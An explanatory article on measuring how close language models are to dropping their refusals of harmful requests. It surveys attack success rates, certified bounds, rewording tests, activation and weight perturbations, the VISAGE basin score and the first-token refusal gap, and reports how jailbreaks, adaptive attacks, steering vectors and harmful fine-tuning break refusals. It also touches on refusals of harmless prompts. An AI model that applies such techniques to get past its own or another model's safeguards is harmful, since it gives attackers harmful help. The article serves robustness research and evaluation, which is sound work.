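# Measuring a language model's safety margin: how close it is to complying with requests it refuses

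## What a safety margin is and why success rates do not show it

A language model's safety margin is the amount of change, effort or luck it would take to get a harmful answer instead of a refusal. Companies train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with malware or fraud. An input that gets a harmful answer from a model that would otherwise refuse is called a jailbreak. To check the training, testers usually send the model a list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Two models that refuse every request on the list both get a count of zero, even if one would answer after a single word was changed and the other would take experts weeks to jailbreak.

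In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) sent 100 harmful requests to four freely downloadable models, and none of the four produced a harmful answer. For each model, they then added up the probabilities of the harmful replies it might have produced instead, within a short opening stretch of text. The total was 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B and about a hundred times higher, 0.211, for Mistral-7B, although the two models had identical test results.

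### How a chat model produces an answer

A chat model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network passes the prompt and the reply so far through a stack of layers. The vector of numbers that a layer holds while it processes a text is called an activation. The last layer outputs a raw score, called a logit, for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

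A decoding method picks each token using the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so a prompt gives one fixed answer. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different answers. Temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax, controls how random the draw is.

Suppose a model can start its reply with one of only two tokens, a refusal token and a compliance token, and the refusal token's logit is higher by 2. At temperature 1, the refusal token has a probability of 0.88. This falls to 0.73 at temperature 2 and rises to 0.98 at temperature 0.5. Greedy decoding picks the refusal token in all three cases. But someone who samples ten replies at temperature 1 has about a 72% chance of getting at least one that starts with the compliance token.

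The chosen token joins the text and the whole step repeats. The probability of a complete reply is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Here *x* is the prompt and the *y*'s are the tokens of the reply. For each prompt, the model therefore assigns a probability to every possible reply, but a test with greedy decoding shows only one of those replies.

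Language models learn to refuse through further training. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes one recent recipe. Developers sample replies to harmful prompts while an added instruction steers the model towards refusing. A separate guard model checks that each reply is a refusal, and training then makes the accepted refusals more probable. On harmless prompts, the training penalizes any drift away from a frozen copy of the original model, because otherwise the model tends to start refusing requests that deserve an answer. The trained model has some probability of refusing each prompt, with a boundary region where harmful and harmless requests on the same topic differ only in intent. Nobody sets the position of that boundary by hand. Kapoor and colleagues also point to earlier findings that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, so harmful text can remain quite probable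 once a reply gets past them.

### What an attack success rate counts

The usual summary of a test is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, that produced a harmful answer according to a judge, which may be a person or another model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that returns 1 or 0 for each reply, and includes the temperature, the decoding method and any standing instructions in the description of the system under test. Changing any of these settings can change the rate.

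*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) calculates success rates for three current models by dividing the number of jailbreaks by the number of attempts. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only when at least four of five judges voted that the reply was harmful. Across the two families of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for the newer Fable 5.1.

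These pooled figures hide how much the success rate of a simple attack varies between models. A single persuasive message, with no follow-up and no search, succeeded in 0.42% of attempts on Fable 5, 3.00% on Opus 4.8 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The Fable 5.1 rate was within one percentage point of the rate for an elaborate search. A tester who had used only the elaborate search would have missed how little effort it takes to break Fable 5.1.

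Averaging over requests can also hide unstable refusals. In *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 refused about 95% of all reworded requests, but counting each request separately showed that unstable refusals were common.

Success rates also depend on the judge that scores the replies. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position*, a critique of research on attacks against language models, that many automated judges count any reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even when its content is harmless. A developer can also get a near-perfect score by running the model's output through a filter that resembles the judge, but this does not stop the harmful answers that the judge misses.

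### The margin as a distance

Suppose, though, that the judge is perfect and the attacks are well chosen. The rate still isn't a margin, and a formal definition makes the reason plain. Take a harmful request *x*, a model *M* with greedy decoding, and a judge *J* that returns 1 when an answer supplies the harm that *x* asks for. Let δ be some change to the request, and fix a way to measure its size. The safety margin at *x* is the size of the smallest change for which the verdict turns to harmful:

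$$m(x)=\min\{\,\mathrm{size}(\delta) : J(x,\,M(x+\delta))=1\,\}$$

The change can be to the request's wording, to the model's activations, by adding noise, or to its weights, the numbers set during training. If the model samples its replies, the definition also needs a probability threshold. For example, the margin could be the smallest change that raises the probability of a harmful answer above 1%.

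If an attacker can make changes only up to size ε and always finds a working change when one exists, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests whose margin is ε or less. It doesn't show how far the other margins are above ε. A model whose margins are all 1.1ε and a model whose margins are all 50ε both have an ASR of 0%. Real attackers also miss changes that would have worked, so the measured ASR can be lower than the true share.

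The definition comes from image classification. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network assign it a chosen wrong label. They measured the size of a change by its L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it, and for every picture they tried they found a mislabeled one that looked almost the same. On handwritten digits, 51% of images were still labeled correctly after random noise had made them barely readable, but none were after deliberately chosen changes about one-sixteenth as strong. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later defined a classifier's robustness on an image as this minimum. To get one number per network, they divided the minimum for each test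 image by the image's L2 norm and averaged the results.

Safety margins are harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that image researchers had a reason to keep changes small, since a large enough change turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, which makes "dog" the right answer. A harmful answer from a language model is wrong whatever the prompt was, so attackers can rewrite a request as much as they like. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how large a rewrite is. Swapping a word for its synonym and inserting "not" are both one-word edits, but inserting "not" can reverse the meaning. Anyone reporting a margin for a language model therefore has to state which changes it covers, how their size was measured, and who judged the results.

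### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

A successful attack finds one change that makes the model comply. The smallest such change can be no larger, so the size of the change found is an upper bound on the margin. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) states the general rule that attacks give only upper bounds and that a lower bound requires a proof.

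The DeepFool results show how loose an upper bound can be. For the same small digit-reading network, a fast one-step attack put the average change needed at 1.0, the method of Szegedy and colleagues put it at 0.25, and DeepFool put it at 0.20. These figures establish only that the network's margin is at most 0.20, and a better attack might lower that bound further.

A failed search for an attack puts no bound on the safety margin. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls robustness a negative goal, because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this, because it usually misses rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A deliberate search is far more likely to find an attack, but if it finds none, the search may just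 have been poor.

Research on image classifiers has shown that a defense can withstand standard attacks and still be easy to break. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defenses from a leading conference. The standard attacks of the time followed the gradient, which means they calculated how each pixel affects the network's error and changed the pixels accordingly. Seven of the nine defenses made the gradient unreliable, for example by adding a random or non-smooth step, so the attacks missed damaging changes that still existed. With attacks adapted to each design, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one in part. They also suggest testing the attack itself by allowing changes of unlimited size. Any classifier must fail under those conditions, so an attack that succeeds less than 100% of the time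 is flawed.

Researchers had broken more than 50 published defenses this way by early 2025, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The paper predicted that the pattern would probably not repeat with language models, because attacks on them take too much time and computing. It did repeat within the year, when Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defenses for language models and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The attack success rates first reported for most of these defenses were near zero. The attackers in the new tests were adaptive, meaning they changed each new attempt based on the model's earlier answers or defenses.

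A lower bound needs a certificate, a proof that no change up to some size alters the verdict. The best-known method for large image networks is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a tight mathematical footing. It replaces a classifier by a vote: add random noise to the picture many times, classify each noisy copy, and return the most common label. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot overturn a clear majority. If the winning label has probability $p_A$, the runner-up $p_B$, and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change with L2 size below

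$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the certified radius is about 0.64. In practice one has to estimate the two probabilities by sampling, so the certificate holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

The guarantee covers only small changes. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was provably right for 49% of images under any change up to size 0.5, and for 12% up to size 3. A change of size 1 is enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to shift a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255. The guarantee also applies only to the voting system, not to the original network.

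Some published "lower bounds" are only estimates. For more than 96% of test images on two large networks, the CLEVER score from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) was below the distances that two attacks had found. In the remaining cases it was not, even though those distances are upper bounds, which a proven lower bound can never exceed.

Certificates for language models cover even less. SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks, uses the voting idea by randomly altering characters in several copies of a prompt and following the majority outcome. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the formula for the vote. If each altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability 0.8, at least half of ten copies will fail with probability 0.994. But the proof assumes that a jailbreak stops working once some number *k* of its characters change. *Towards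 Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tested that assumption and found that success fades gradually as more characters change, so it uses a weaker, probabilistic assumption instead. Under either assumption, the guarantee applies to jailbreaks that are fragile to character changes and gives little information about the distance to the nearest harmful answer.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, come closer to a true lower bound. They take a vote over copies of a request with random parts removed, and certify that the result holds if no more than a limited number of tokens are changed. The certificate does not cover rewriting the whole request in new words, which changes more tokens than the limit allows.

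### Why a raw score is not a distance

With exact margins out of reach, it is tempting to read off one of the scores that the model computes anyway. A two-number example shows the danger. Let a classifier refuse whenever the score

$$f(x_1,x_2)=3x_1+4x_2-5$$

is positive. At the point (3, 4) the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. For a linear classifier the distance to the boundary has an exact formula, the score divided by the length of the weight vector. That length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the point lies at distance 4. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8), where the score is zero.

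Doubling the weights and the offset, to (6, 8) and −10, doubles the score at (3, 4) to 40. It also doubles the length of the weight vector, so the distance to the boundary is still 4. The two classifiers make the same decision on every input, so the higher score does not mean a larger safety margin. Two classifiers can also give the same score at different distances from the boundary. A classifier with weights (30, 40) and offset −230 scores (3, 4) at 20, as the original does, but its boundary is only 0.4 away.

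Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a defense that trains a network at a high softmax temperature and then runs it at temperature 1. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it had mainly inflated the logits, whose average total size rose from 5.8 to 482. The larger logits flattened the gradients that older attacks needed. Attacks that Carlini and Wagner designed not to depend on those gradients succeeded on every image. The average change to an image needed to fool the network had risen from 1.76 to 2.2 for handwritten digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 for small color photographs. This distance had therefore grown by a factor of less than two, while the logits had grown by a factor of more than eighty.

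The same caution applies to the difference between a language model's scores for refusing words and its scores for complying words. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) computes such a difference just before the first token of the reply, using short lists of words like "Sorry" and "Sure". It describes the result as a margin between words and says that this does not measure the safety of the finished answer.

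Researchers have nonetheless tried to measure the margin in several ways, each with its own unit. Only one of these measures, the smallest change that ends a refusal, is a distance as defined above. The others are proxies for that distance or measure how much effort and luck a jailbreak takes.

| Measure | What the tester does | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that ends a refusal | Alters the wording, the activations or the weights until the model answers | Size of the change |
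| Refusal–affirmation gap | Subtracts the highest logit among complying first tokens from the highest among refusing ones | Logits |
| Harmful reachability | Adds up the probability of harmful answers to one fixed prompt | Probability, 0 to 1 |
| Attempts to a jailbreak | Repeats or revises the attack until one attempt works | Number of attempts |
| Position relative to the refusal direction | Compares a request's activation with the average difference between harmful and harmless requests | Angle |
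| Cost of breaking a deployed system | Has experts attack the whole product and records what it takes | Hours or dollars |

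## The smallest change that ends a refusal: rewordings, internal noise and altered weights

To find out how much change it takes to end a refusal, a tester can alter the wording of the request, the activations inside the network or the model's weights. Any user can reword a request, but changing activations or weights usually requires a copy of the model, so researchers run those experiments on freely downloadable models.

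### Rewording the request

In *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, Thomas Heverin started with requests for ransomware text, keylogger code and other malware that OpenAI's models had already refused (66 for GPT-4.1 and 65 for GPT-4o). Each request had 25 variants, which gave the model a role, changed the amount of detail, added a limit, or made the request hypothetical or more abstract. Heverin sorted the 3,274 replies by hand into refusals, partial answers and full answers.

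GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variants and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%. Yet 18 of the 65 requests to GPT-4o (27.7%) and 21 of the 66 to GPT-4.1 (31.8%) got a partial or full answer to at least one of their 25 variants. The answered variants were concentrated in a minority of requests. If every variant had the same 5.3% chance of getting an answer from GPT-4.1, about 74% of the requests would have had at least one answered variant. Instead, all 87 answered variants came from 21 requests, or about four each. Most requests were refused in all 25 variants, and a minority were close to being answered.

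Compliance depended more on what was requested than on how the request was reworded. GPT-4.1 complied with 24.0% of the reworded requests for ransomware text and GPT-4o with 16.0%, but neither complied with any request for malware code. The kind of rewording had only a weak effect, below 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Heverin summarized the results with Shannon entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of outcomes is:

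$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here the *p*'s are the shares of refusals, partial answers and full answers. A request with 25 refusals has an entropy of 0 bits, one with 24 refusals and one full answer has 0.24, and an even three-way split would have 1.58. Over all replies, the entropy was 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1, and the median request had an entropy of zero on both models. The measure is flawed as a safety score because 25 full answers would also give zero. It also ignores how large each rewording was.

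There are two other reasons to doubt that a third of the refusals were one small edit from failure. Some variants asked for less than the original, for instance only a general description, so an answer to them may have been less harmful. And the model replied to each variant only once, so it may have complied with some of them by chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that changing only the random seed, the number that starts the sampling, flipped 12–24% of prompts between refusal and compliance at temperature 1, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, which should give one fixed answer, 5–12% flipped, presumably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

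GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are also old models by now, but a newer test partly addresses both doubts. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that for 344 of 647 requests, Google's Gemma-4-31B refused the blunt wording in all eight samples but answered a softer one. Two graders compared the answers with the blunt request, and for 297 of the 344, both found at least one harmful answer. So few of these switches from refusing to answering can be explained by the softer wording asking for something milder, and the repeated sampling makes luck a less likely explanation.

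Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied the refusal boundary using harmless requests that look risky. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 such requests and sent the resulting prompts, about 10,000 in all, to nine models. For each refused prompt, they found the five most similar prompts that the same model had accepted and scored how differently the model had processed the refused and accepted prompts. The score combines differences in token vectors (weight 0.4), token probabilities (0.1) and perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model (0.5). A refusal with an average score of 0.75 or more counts as severely confused.

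Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of these harmless prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but 40.9% of Mistral's refusals were severely confused, against 0.4% of Qwen's. Much of this hundredfold gap comes from where the cutoff for "severely confused" falls. The average scores were 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen, with a spread of less than 0.04, so the cutoff is just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's. If the scores follow a bell curve, the difference in averages alone would put about 37% of Mistral's refusals and 1% of Qwen's above the cutoff. Qwen still looks more consistent, but the hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference. The test also covers only refusals of harmless requests, and a model could be erratic on those while consistently refusing harmful ones.

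### Adding noise to the activations

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, left the request alone and added random noise to the activations of one layer while the model wrote its reply. They did this for every layer of 12 models, with 100 harmful requests. To track the effect, they used the negative log-likelihood of the model's original reply *y* to the prompt *x*:

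$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)=-\sum_{t}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

The negative log-likelihood of the original reply rises as that reply becomes less probable. Suppose a refusal has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.95. The whole refusal then has a 60% chance and a negative log-likelihood of 0.51. If noise lowers each token's probability to 0.7, the chance falls to 3% and the value rises to 3.57. The calculation needs no judge or list of harmful phrases, so a tester can apply it the same way to any model. But the value also rises when the model switches to a differently worded refusal or to nonsense, so it measures sensitivity to noise. Gu and colleagues still needed a judge to tell when the model had given a harmful answer.

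The shifts they describe as small appear to be large. They rescaled the noise so that its numbers had the same mean and standard deviation as the activation's. A vector's length depends only on those two values and on how many numbers it has, so the noise was exactly as long as the activation. A random vector is usually almost at right angles to the activation, so adding one of equal length turns the activation by about 45 degrees.

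With shifts of this size at the most vulnerable layer, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests, and the chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B to 45%. The Llama figure depended heavily on the noise drawn, ranging from 42% to 65% across three random seeds in a separate check.

Gu and colleagues also counted a request as broken if noise at any layer produced a harmful answer, which gave 96% for Llama and 89% for Qwen. These higher figures are less reliable because the judge matched human labels on only 79% of replies and had about 30 chances to misjudge each request. A judge that wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies, independently at each of 32 layers, would count 81% of requests as broken even if every reply were safe.

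In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) tested shorter shifts and used a stricter definition of harmful answers. They added 1,000 random directions, one at a time, to the middle layer and sent 100 requests that the models otherwise never answered harmfully. Shifts three-quarters as long as the average activation produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, and shifts half as long as the average activation did so 3.8% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B. Incoherent replies counted as safe, and human checks confirmed 94% of the judge's harmful verdicts. Llama lost less than 1% of its accuracy on a general knowledge test, so the shift did not broadly damage the model.

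The Llama figure is an average across topics, which range from 13% for fraud to 0.1% for sexual content. The two studies also used different layers and judges, so the length of the shift is not the only reason for the gap between 4.6% and 41%.

Gu and colleagues then tried to make the refusals sturdier. For 20 steps, they trained the model to keep giving its original replies while they added noise at the fragile layers. They blended the new weights with the old ones to protect the model's general abilities. On held-out cases, the attack success rate, averaged over the weakest layer and its neighbors, fell from 57% to 22% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 29% to 9% for Qwen-2.5-7B, but only from 35% to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B.

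The blending probably explains the weak result for Llama-3.1-8B. Its final weights were 10% retrained and 90% original, compared with an even blend for the other two models, because a larger retrained share would have lowered its accuracy too much on a test of common sense. Qwen's score on math problems also dropped, from 91% to 87%. The held-out cases used random noise, as the training did, so they don't show whether the models are protected against a shift chosen to do damage.

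### Changing the weights: the safety basin and VISAGE

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) carried out the best-known early study of adding noise to a model's weights, *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and shifted the weights along it in steps, up to half that size either way. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests and counted every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful. Gibberish could therefore be counted as harmful, but they report that the altered models still wrote fluently.

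All four models they tested kept refusing under small changes. Past a certain size of change, the attack success rate shot up almost like a step. Peng and colleagues named the safe region around the original weights the "safety basin" and summarized it with a score called VISAGE:

$$\text{VISAGE}=\mathbb{E}_{\alpha\sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\left[S_{\max}-S(\theta+\alpha\hat d)\right],\quad S<S_{\max}$$

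Here θ is the model's weights, $\hat d$ is the scaled random direction, and α is the size of the step, drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. *S* is the attack success rate of the altered copy, in percent, and $S_{\max}$ is 100. The score is therefore 100 minus the average attack success rate of the altered copies. Peng and colleagues averaged it over three random directions, because adding more barely changed the result.

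Peng and colleagues call the VISAGE score an average safety margin, but they describe it as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. The score is not a distance, because the condition at the end of the formula leaves out copies that have failed completely. A model that refuses everything up to a step of 0.1 and fails completely beyond it would score 100. So would a model that does the same at 0.4, although its basin is four times as wide. If the failed copies counted, the scores would be 20 and 80.

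The score separated models that ordinary testing barely distinguished. The table also shows the effect of removing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

| Model | Harmful answers to 520 requests | VISAGE | VISAGE without a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 2 | 90.4 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 1 | 85.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
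| Vicuna-7B v1.5 | 13 | 77.4 | 73.6 |

A VISAGE score describes a model together with its system prompt. LLaMA3 has no system prompt of its own and got its highest score with the one written for LLaMA2. Without system prompts, Mistral drops below Vicuna. An older version of Mistral fell from 74.1 to 20.8 without its system prompt.

Peng and colleagues proposed using the score to predict how much fine-tuning, or further training on a user's own examples, would weaken a model's refusals, but their evidence is thin. They fine-tuned LLaMA2 and Vicuna on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. After 10 examples, LLaMA2 answered 85.2% of the 520 requests and Vicuna 89.2%; after 100, they answered 95.4% and 96.7%. LLaMA2, which had the higher VISAGE score, answered slightly fewer each time, but with only two models, chance alone would give the right order half the time. The number of harmful answers before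 fine-tuning (1 for LLaMA2, 13 for Vicuna) also predicted the order, so this test doesn't show that VISAGE adds anything. The fine-tuning data mattered far more. When the researchers mixed in 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, LLaMA2 answered only 0.2% of the requests and Vicuna 1.3%.

Later researchers have used VISAGE to evaluate defenses. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) proposes a way to restore refusals after fine-tuning. It reports a score of 56.1 for this method, also based on random directions, and lower scores for all the alternatives it compares.

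### Random directions and chosen ones

Random changes make refusals look sturdier than they are. Suppose the boundary between refusing and answering is flat and the shortest distance to it is *m*. In a space with *d* dimensions, a random step of length *r* typically moves the model only about *r*/√*d* toward or away from the boundary, so the step must be about √*d* times as long as *m* to have even a 16% chance of crossing. That factor is 64 for an activation in Llama-3.1-8B, which contains 4,096 numbers, and about 84,000 for a model with seven billion weights. Real boundaries curve, so these factors are only rough guides.

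Gu and colleagues compared random and chosen shifts of the same length in a model's activations. They used a gradient to choose the direction that makes a harmful reply more probable. At the most vulnerable layer, the success rate was 41% with random shifts and 82% with chosen ones for Llama-3.1-8B, and 45% and 74% for Qwen-2.5-7B. The two kinds of shift may differ much more in the length needed to end a refusal than these rates suggest, since even the random shifts were long enough to break many refusals. Gu and colleagues kept the length fixed, so they didn't measure the margin itself. To do that, a tester would have to shorten the chosen shift until the refusal came back.

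Developers sometimes steer a model by adding a vector to its activations, for example to change its style or output format, and this can unintentionally make the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), a vector for "self-awareness" raised the attack success rate of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 4% to 42%. Some other vectors made models safer, and the effect tracked each vector's overlap with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that vectors meant to make models more compliant, or to make them answer in the data format JSON, lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests for every model tested, though the JSON vectors lowered it less.

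In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) found an even sharper contrast between random and worst-case directions when they altered a model's weights. They confirmed the basin for random directions and found that it grows with model size. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. They then searched for the worst direction of the same length. Along that direction, the model lost its refusals and its other abilities at the smallest step they plotted.

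Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. Fine-tuning on data similar to a model's original training data preserved refusals about as well as random noise did. Ten training steps on harmful examples pushed the model in a direction along which its refusals collapsed quickly, while its math, coding and general knowledge held up. A wide basin may therefore be a reasonable sign that a model will survive well-meant fine-tuning, but it is weak evidence that the model will survive an attacker's. Chen and colleagues have some evidence that a wide basin helps with well-meant fine-tuning. A model they trained with noise added to its weights withstood later noise better and lost less in later fine-tuning. However, their test measured general abilities, and the model had only 127 million weights.

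They also derived a guarantee from randomized smoothing, the voting method that gives certificates for image classifiers. It applies to a model that runs with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights. If that model gives safe replies to a share *p* of requests, then after any fine-tuning that moves the weights by a total distance Δ, the safe share is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

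where Φ is the normal distribution's cumulative function. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and *p* = 0.9. With those values, the guaranteed share falls to 50% once the weights have moved by 0.0038. The noise that the model shrugs off is far longer. Spread over seven billion weights, it has a length of about 250, or some 65,000 times the distance at which the guarantee drops to half. A training step that changes each weight by just 0.00001 moves the model by about 0.8, which already leaves the guarantee worthless. Chen and colleagues themselves call it loose.

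Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, mapped the basin along two directions in Llama-2-7B. One, the alignment direction, runs from the unaligned base model to the version trained to refuse, and the model could move a long way along it and stay safe. Safety fell quickly along the other, the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two are almost at right angles, so Yang and colleagues penalized movement at right angles to the alignment direction during fine-tuning. With 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful, the share of harmful replies was 4.0%, compared with 17.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the task was the same. The right angle can't fully explain why harmful fine-tuning reduces safety so quickly, because random directions are also almost at right angles to the alignment direction, and models tolerate those well.

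Rewording studies have the same weakness as tests that use random noise. Heverin's variants came from a fixed list prepared without looking at the models' replies. Attackers who adapt to the replies do far better, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defenses they tested this way. Even without adapting, an attacker can keep sending random variations of a prompt until one works.

### Three margins without a common unit

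Suppose a model stops refusing after one sentence is reworded, after an activation is shifted by three-quarters of its length, or after its weights change by 30%. These figures don't show which margin is the smallest, because they are in different units. Even studies of the same kind of change don't always share a unit. Peng and colleagues measured noise relative to the size of each layer's weights, while Chen and colleagues used an absolute amount per weight.

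Chen and colleagues did look for a way to convert between weights and wording. The model's first step multiplies each token's input vector *x* by a matrix of weights *W*. A change to the weights, $\delta_W$, and a change to the input, $\delta_x$, can therefore produce the same activation:

$$Wx+\delta_W x = W(x+\delta_x)$$

A model that withstands every weight change up to some size also withstands the equivalent input changes. But few real edits are that small, and those are mostly trivial, such as replacing a word's token with the version that starts with a space. The argument does not cover edits that change how the text is split into tokens, and Chen and colleagues present it as a heuristic.

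The same change to the weights can have opposite effects on different prompts. Peng and colleagues tried six published jailbreaks for LLaMA2, and four worked on the unaltered model. On some slightly altered copies, these jailbreaks succeeded far less often. Noise in the weights that leaves a plain refusal intact can therefore also restore one that a jailbreak had removed. The distance to failure depends on the prompt as well as the model.

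## The gap between refusing and complying at the first word

Without changing anything, a tester who can read a model's logits can get a first idea of how firmly the model refuses. The logits for the first token include scores for the words that usually open a refusal and for those that usually open a compliant answer. In *Logit-Gap Steering*, Li and Liu (2025, revised October 2026) subtract one score from the other and call the result the refusal–affirmation gap.

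### How the gap is calculated

The gap is the highest logit among refusing first tokens minus the highest among complying ones:

$$\Delta_0=\max_{t\in R}\ell_t(h_0)-\max_{t\in A}\ell_t(h_0)$$

Here $h_0$ is the model's last activation before the reply begins, $\ell_t$ is the logit of token *t*, *R* is a list of refusing tokens and *A* is a list of complying tokens. If the top refusing token has a logit of 21 and the top complying token has a logit of 18, the gap is 3. A negative gap means that a complying token is ahead. The gap depends only on the top token in each list.

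Li and Liu compiled the lists by hand after sending harmful, harmless and neutral questions to models and collecting the first tokens of the replies. The complying list has eight entries, such as "Sure" and "Certainly", and the refusing list has about two dozen, such as "Sorry", "cannot" and "Unfortunately". Some refusing entries are ambiguous. "However" and "No" can also open a helpful answer, and one entry is a phrase that starts with "I", as many helpful replies do.

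A measure taken at the first token is useful only if the model starts refusing there. Li and Liu found that this held for 92% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model. The remaining prompts would need a measure that covers several tokens.

The gap can depend heavily on which words are in the lists. In a test on 100 prompts, adding synonyms changed nothing, because the top-scoring tokens were already there. But cutting each list to three entries lowered the average gap of Llama-3.2-1B from 12.7 to −0.3, and the share of prompts with a positive gap fell from 100% to 52%. Presumably the short lists left out the tokens the model usually uses to refuse. Li and Liu therefore recommend reporting the exact tokens and using the gap only within one model, since tokenizers split words differently.

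### What safety training does to the gap

Li and Liu measured the gap on 520 harmful prompts for three small models, each before and after safety training. The odds in the last column compare the top refusing token with the top complying one at temperature 1.

| Model | Median gap before | Median gap after | Odds after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 330,000 to 1 |
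| gemma-2-2b | +2.4 | +14.8 | 2.7 million to 1 |

Under the softmax, the ratio between two tokens' probabilities is *e* to the power of the difference between their logits, so a difference of 1.5 makes one token about 4.5 times as likely as the other ($e^{1.5} \approx 4.5$). Before training, the Qwen model was about 45 times as likely to start complying as to start refusing on the median prompt, while the other two were already more likely to start refusing. Training shifted the gap toward refusing on 97.5% to 99.8% of the prompts, depending on the model.

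These odds depend on the sampling temperature. At temperature 2, Llama's fall to about 570 to 1. The odds also compare only two tokens. Other tokens have some probability too, and a harmful answer can start with a word on neither list, so odds of 330,000 to 1 don't mean that the model complies once in 330,000 replies.

Like other raw scores, the gap doesn't measure how far the activation is from the boundary. Li and Liu suggest informally that training on refusals pushes apart the weights that produce the refusing and complying logits. This could widen the gap without moving the activation further from the boundary, as defensive distillation can.

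### Why a wide gap at one prompt can close at another

To test how much protection the gap gives, Li and Liu attacked the trained models by adding short pieces of text to the harmful requests. They searched for eight such additions per model family and counted the attack as successful on a request if any of the eight worked. It succeeded on 95.2% of the requests for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 91.4% for Llama-3.2-1B. Llama's odds of refusing were about 70,000 times higher than Qwen's, yet the attack failed on only a few more requests. The search took about two minutes on one graphics processor, roughly 125 times less computing than a single search with an older gradient-based method.

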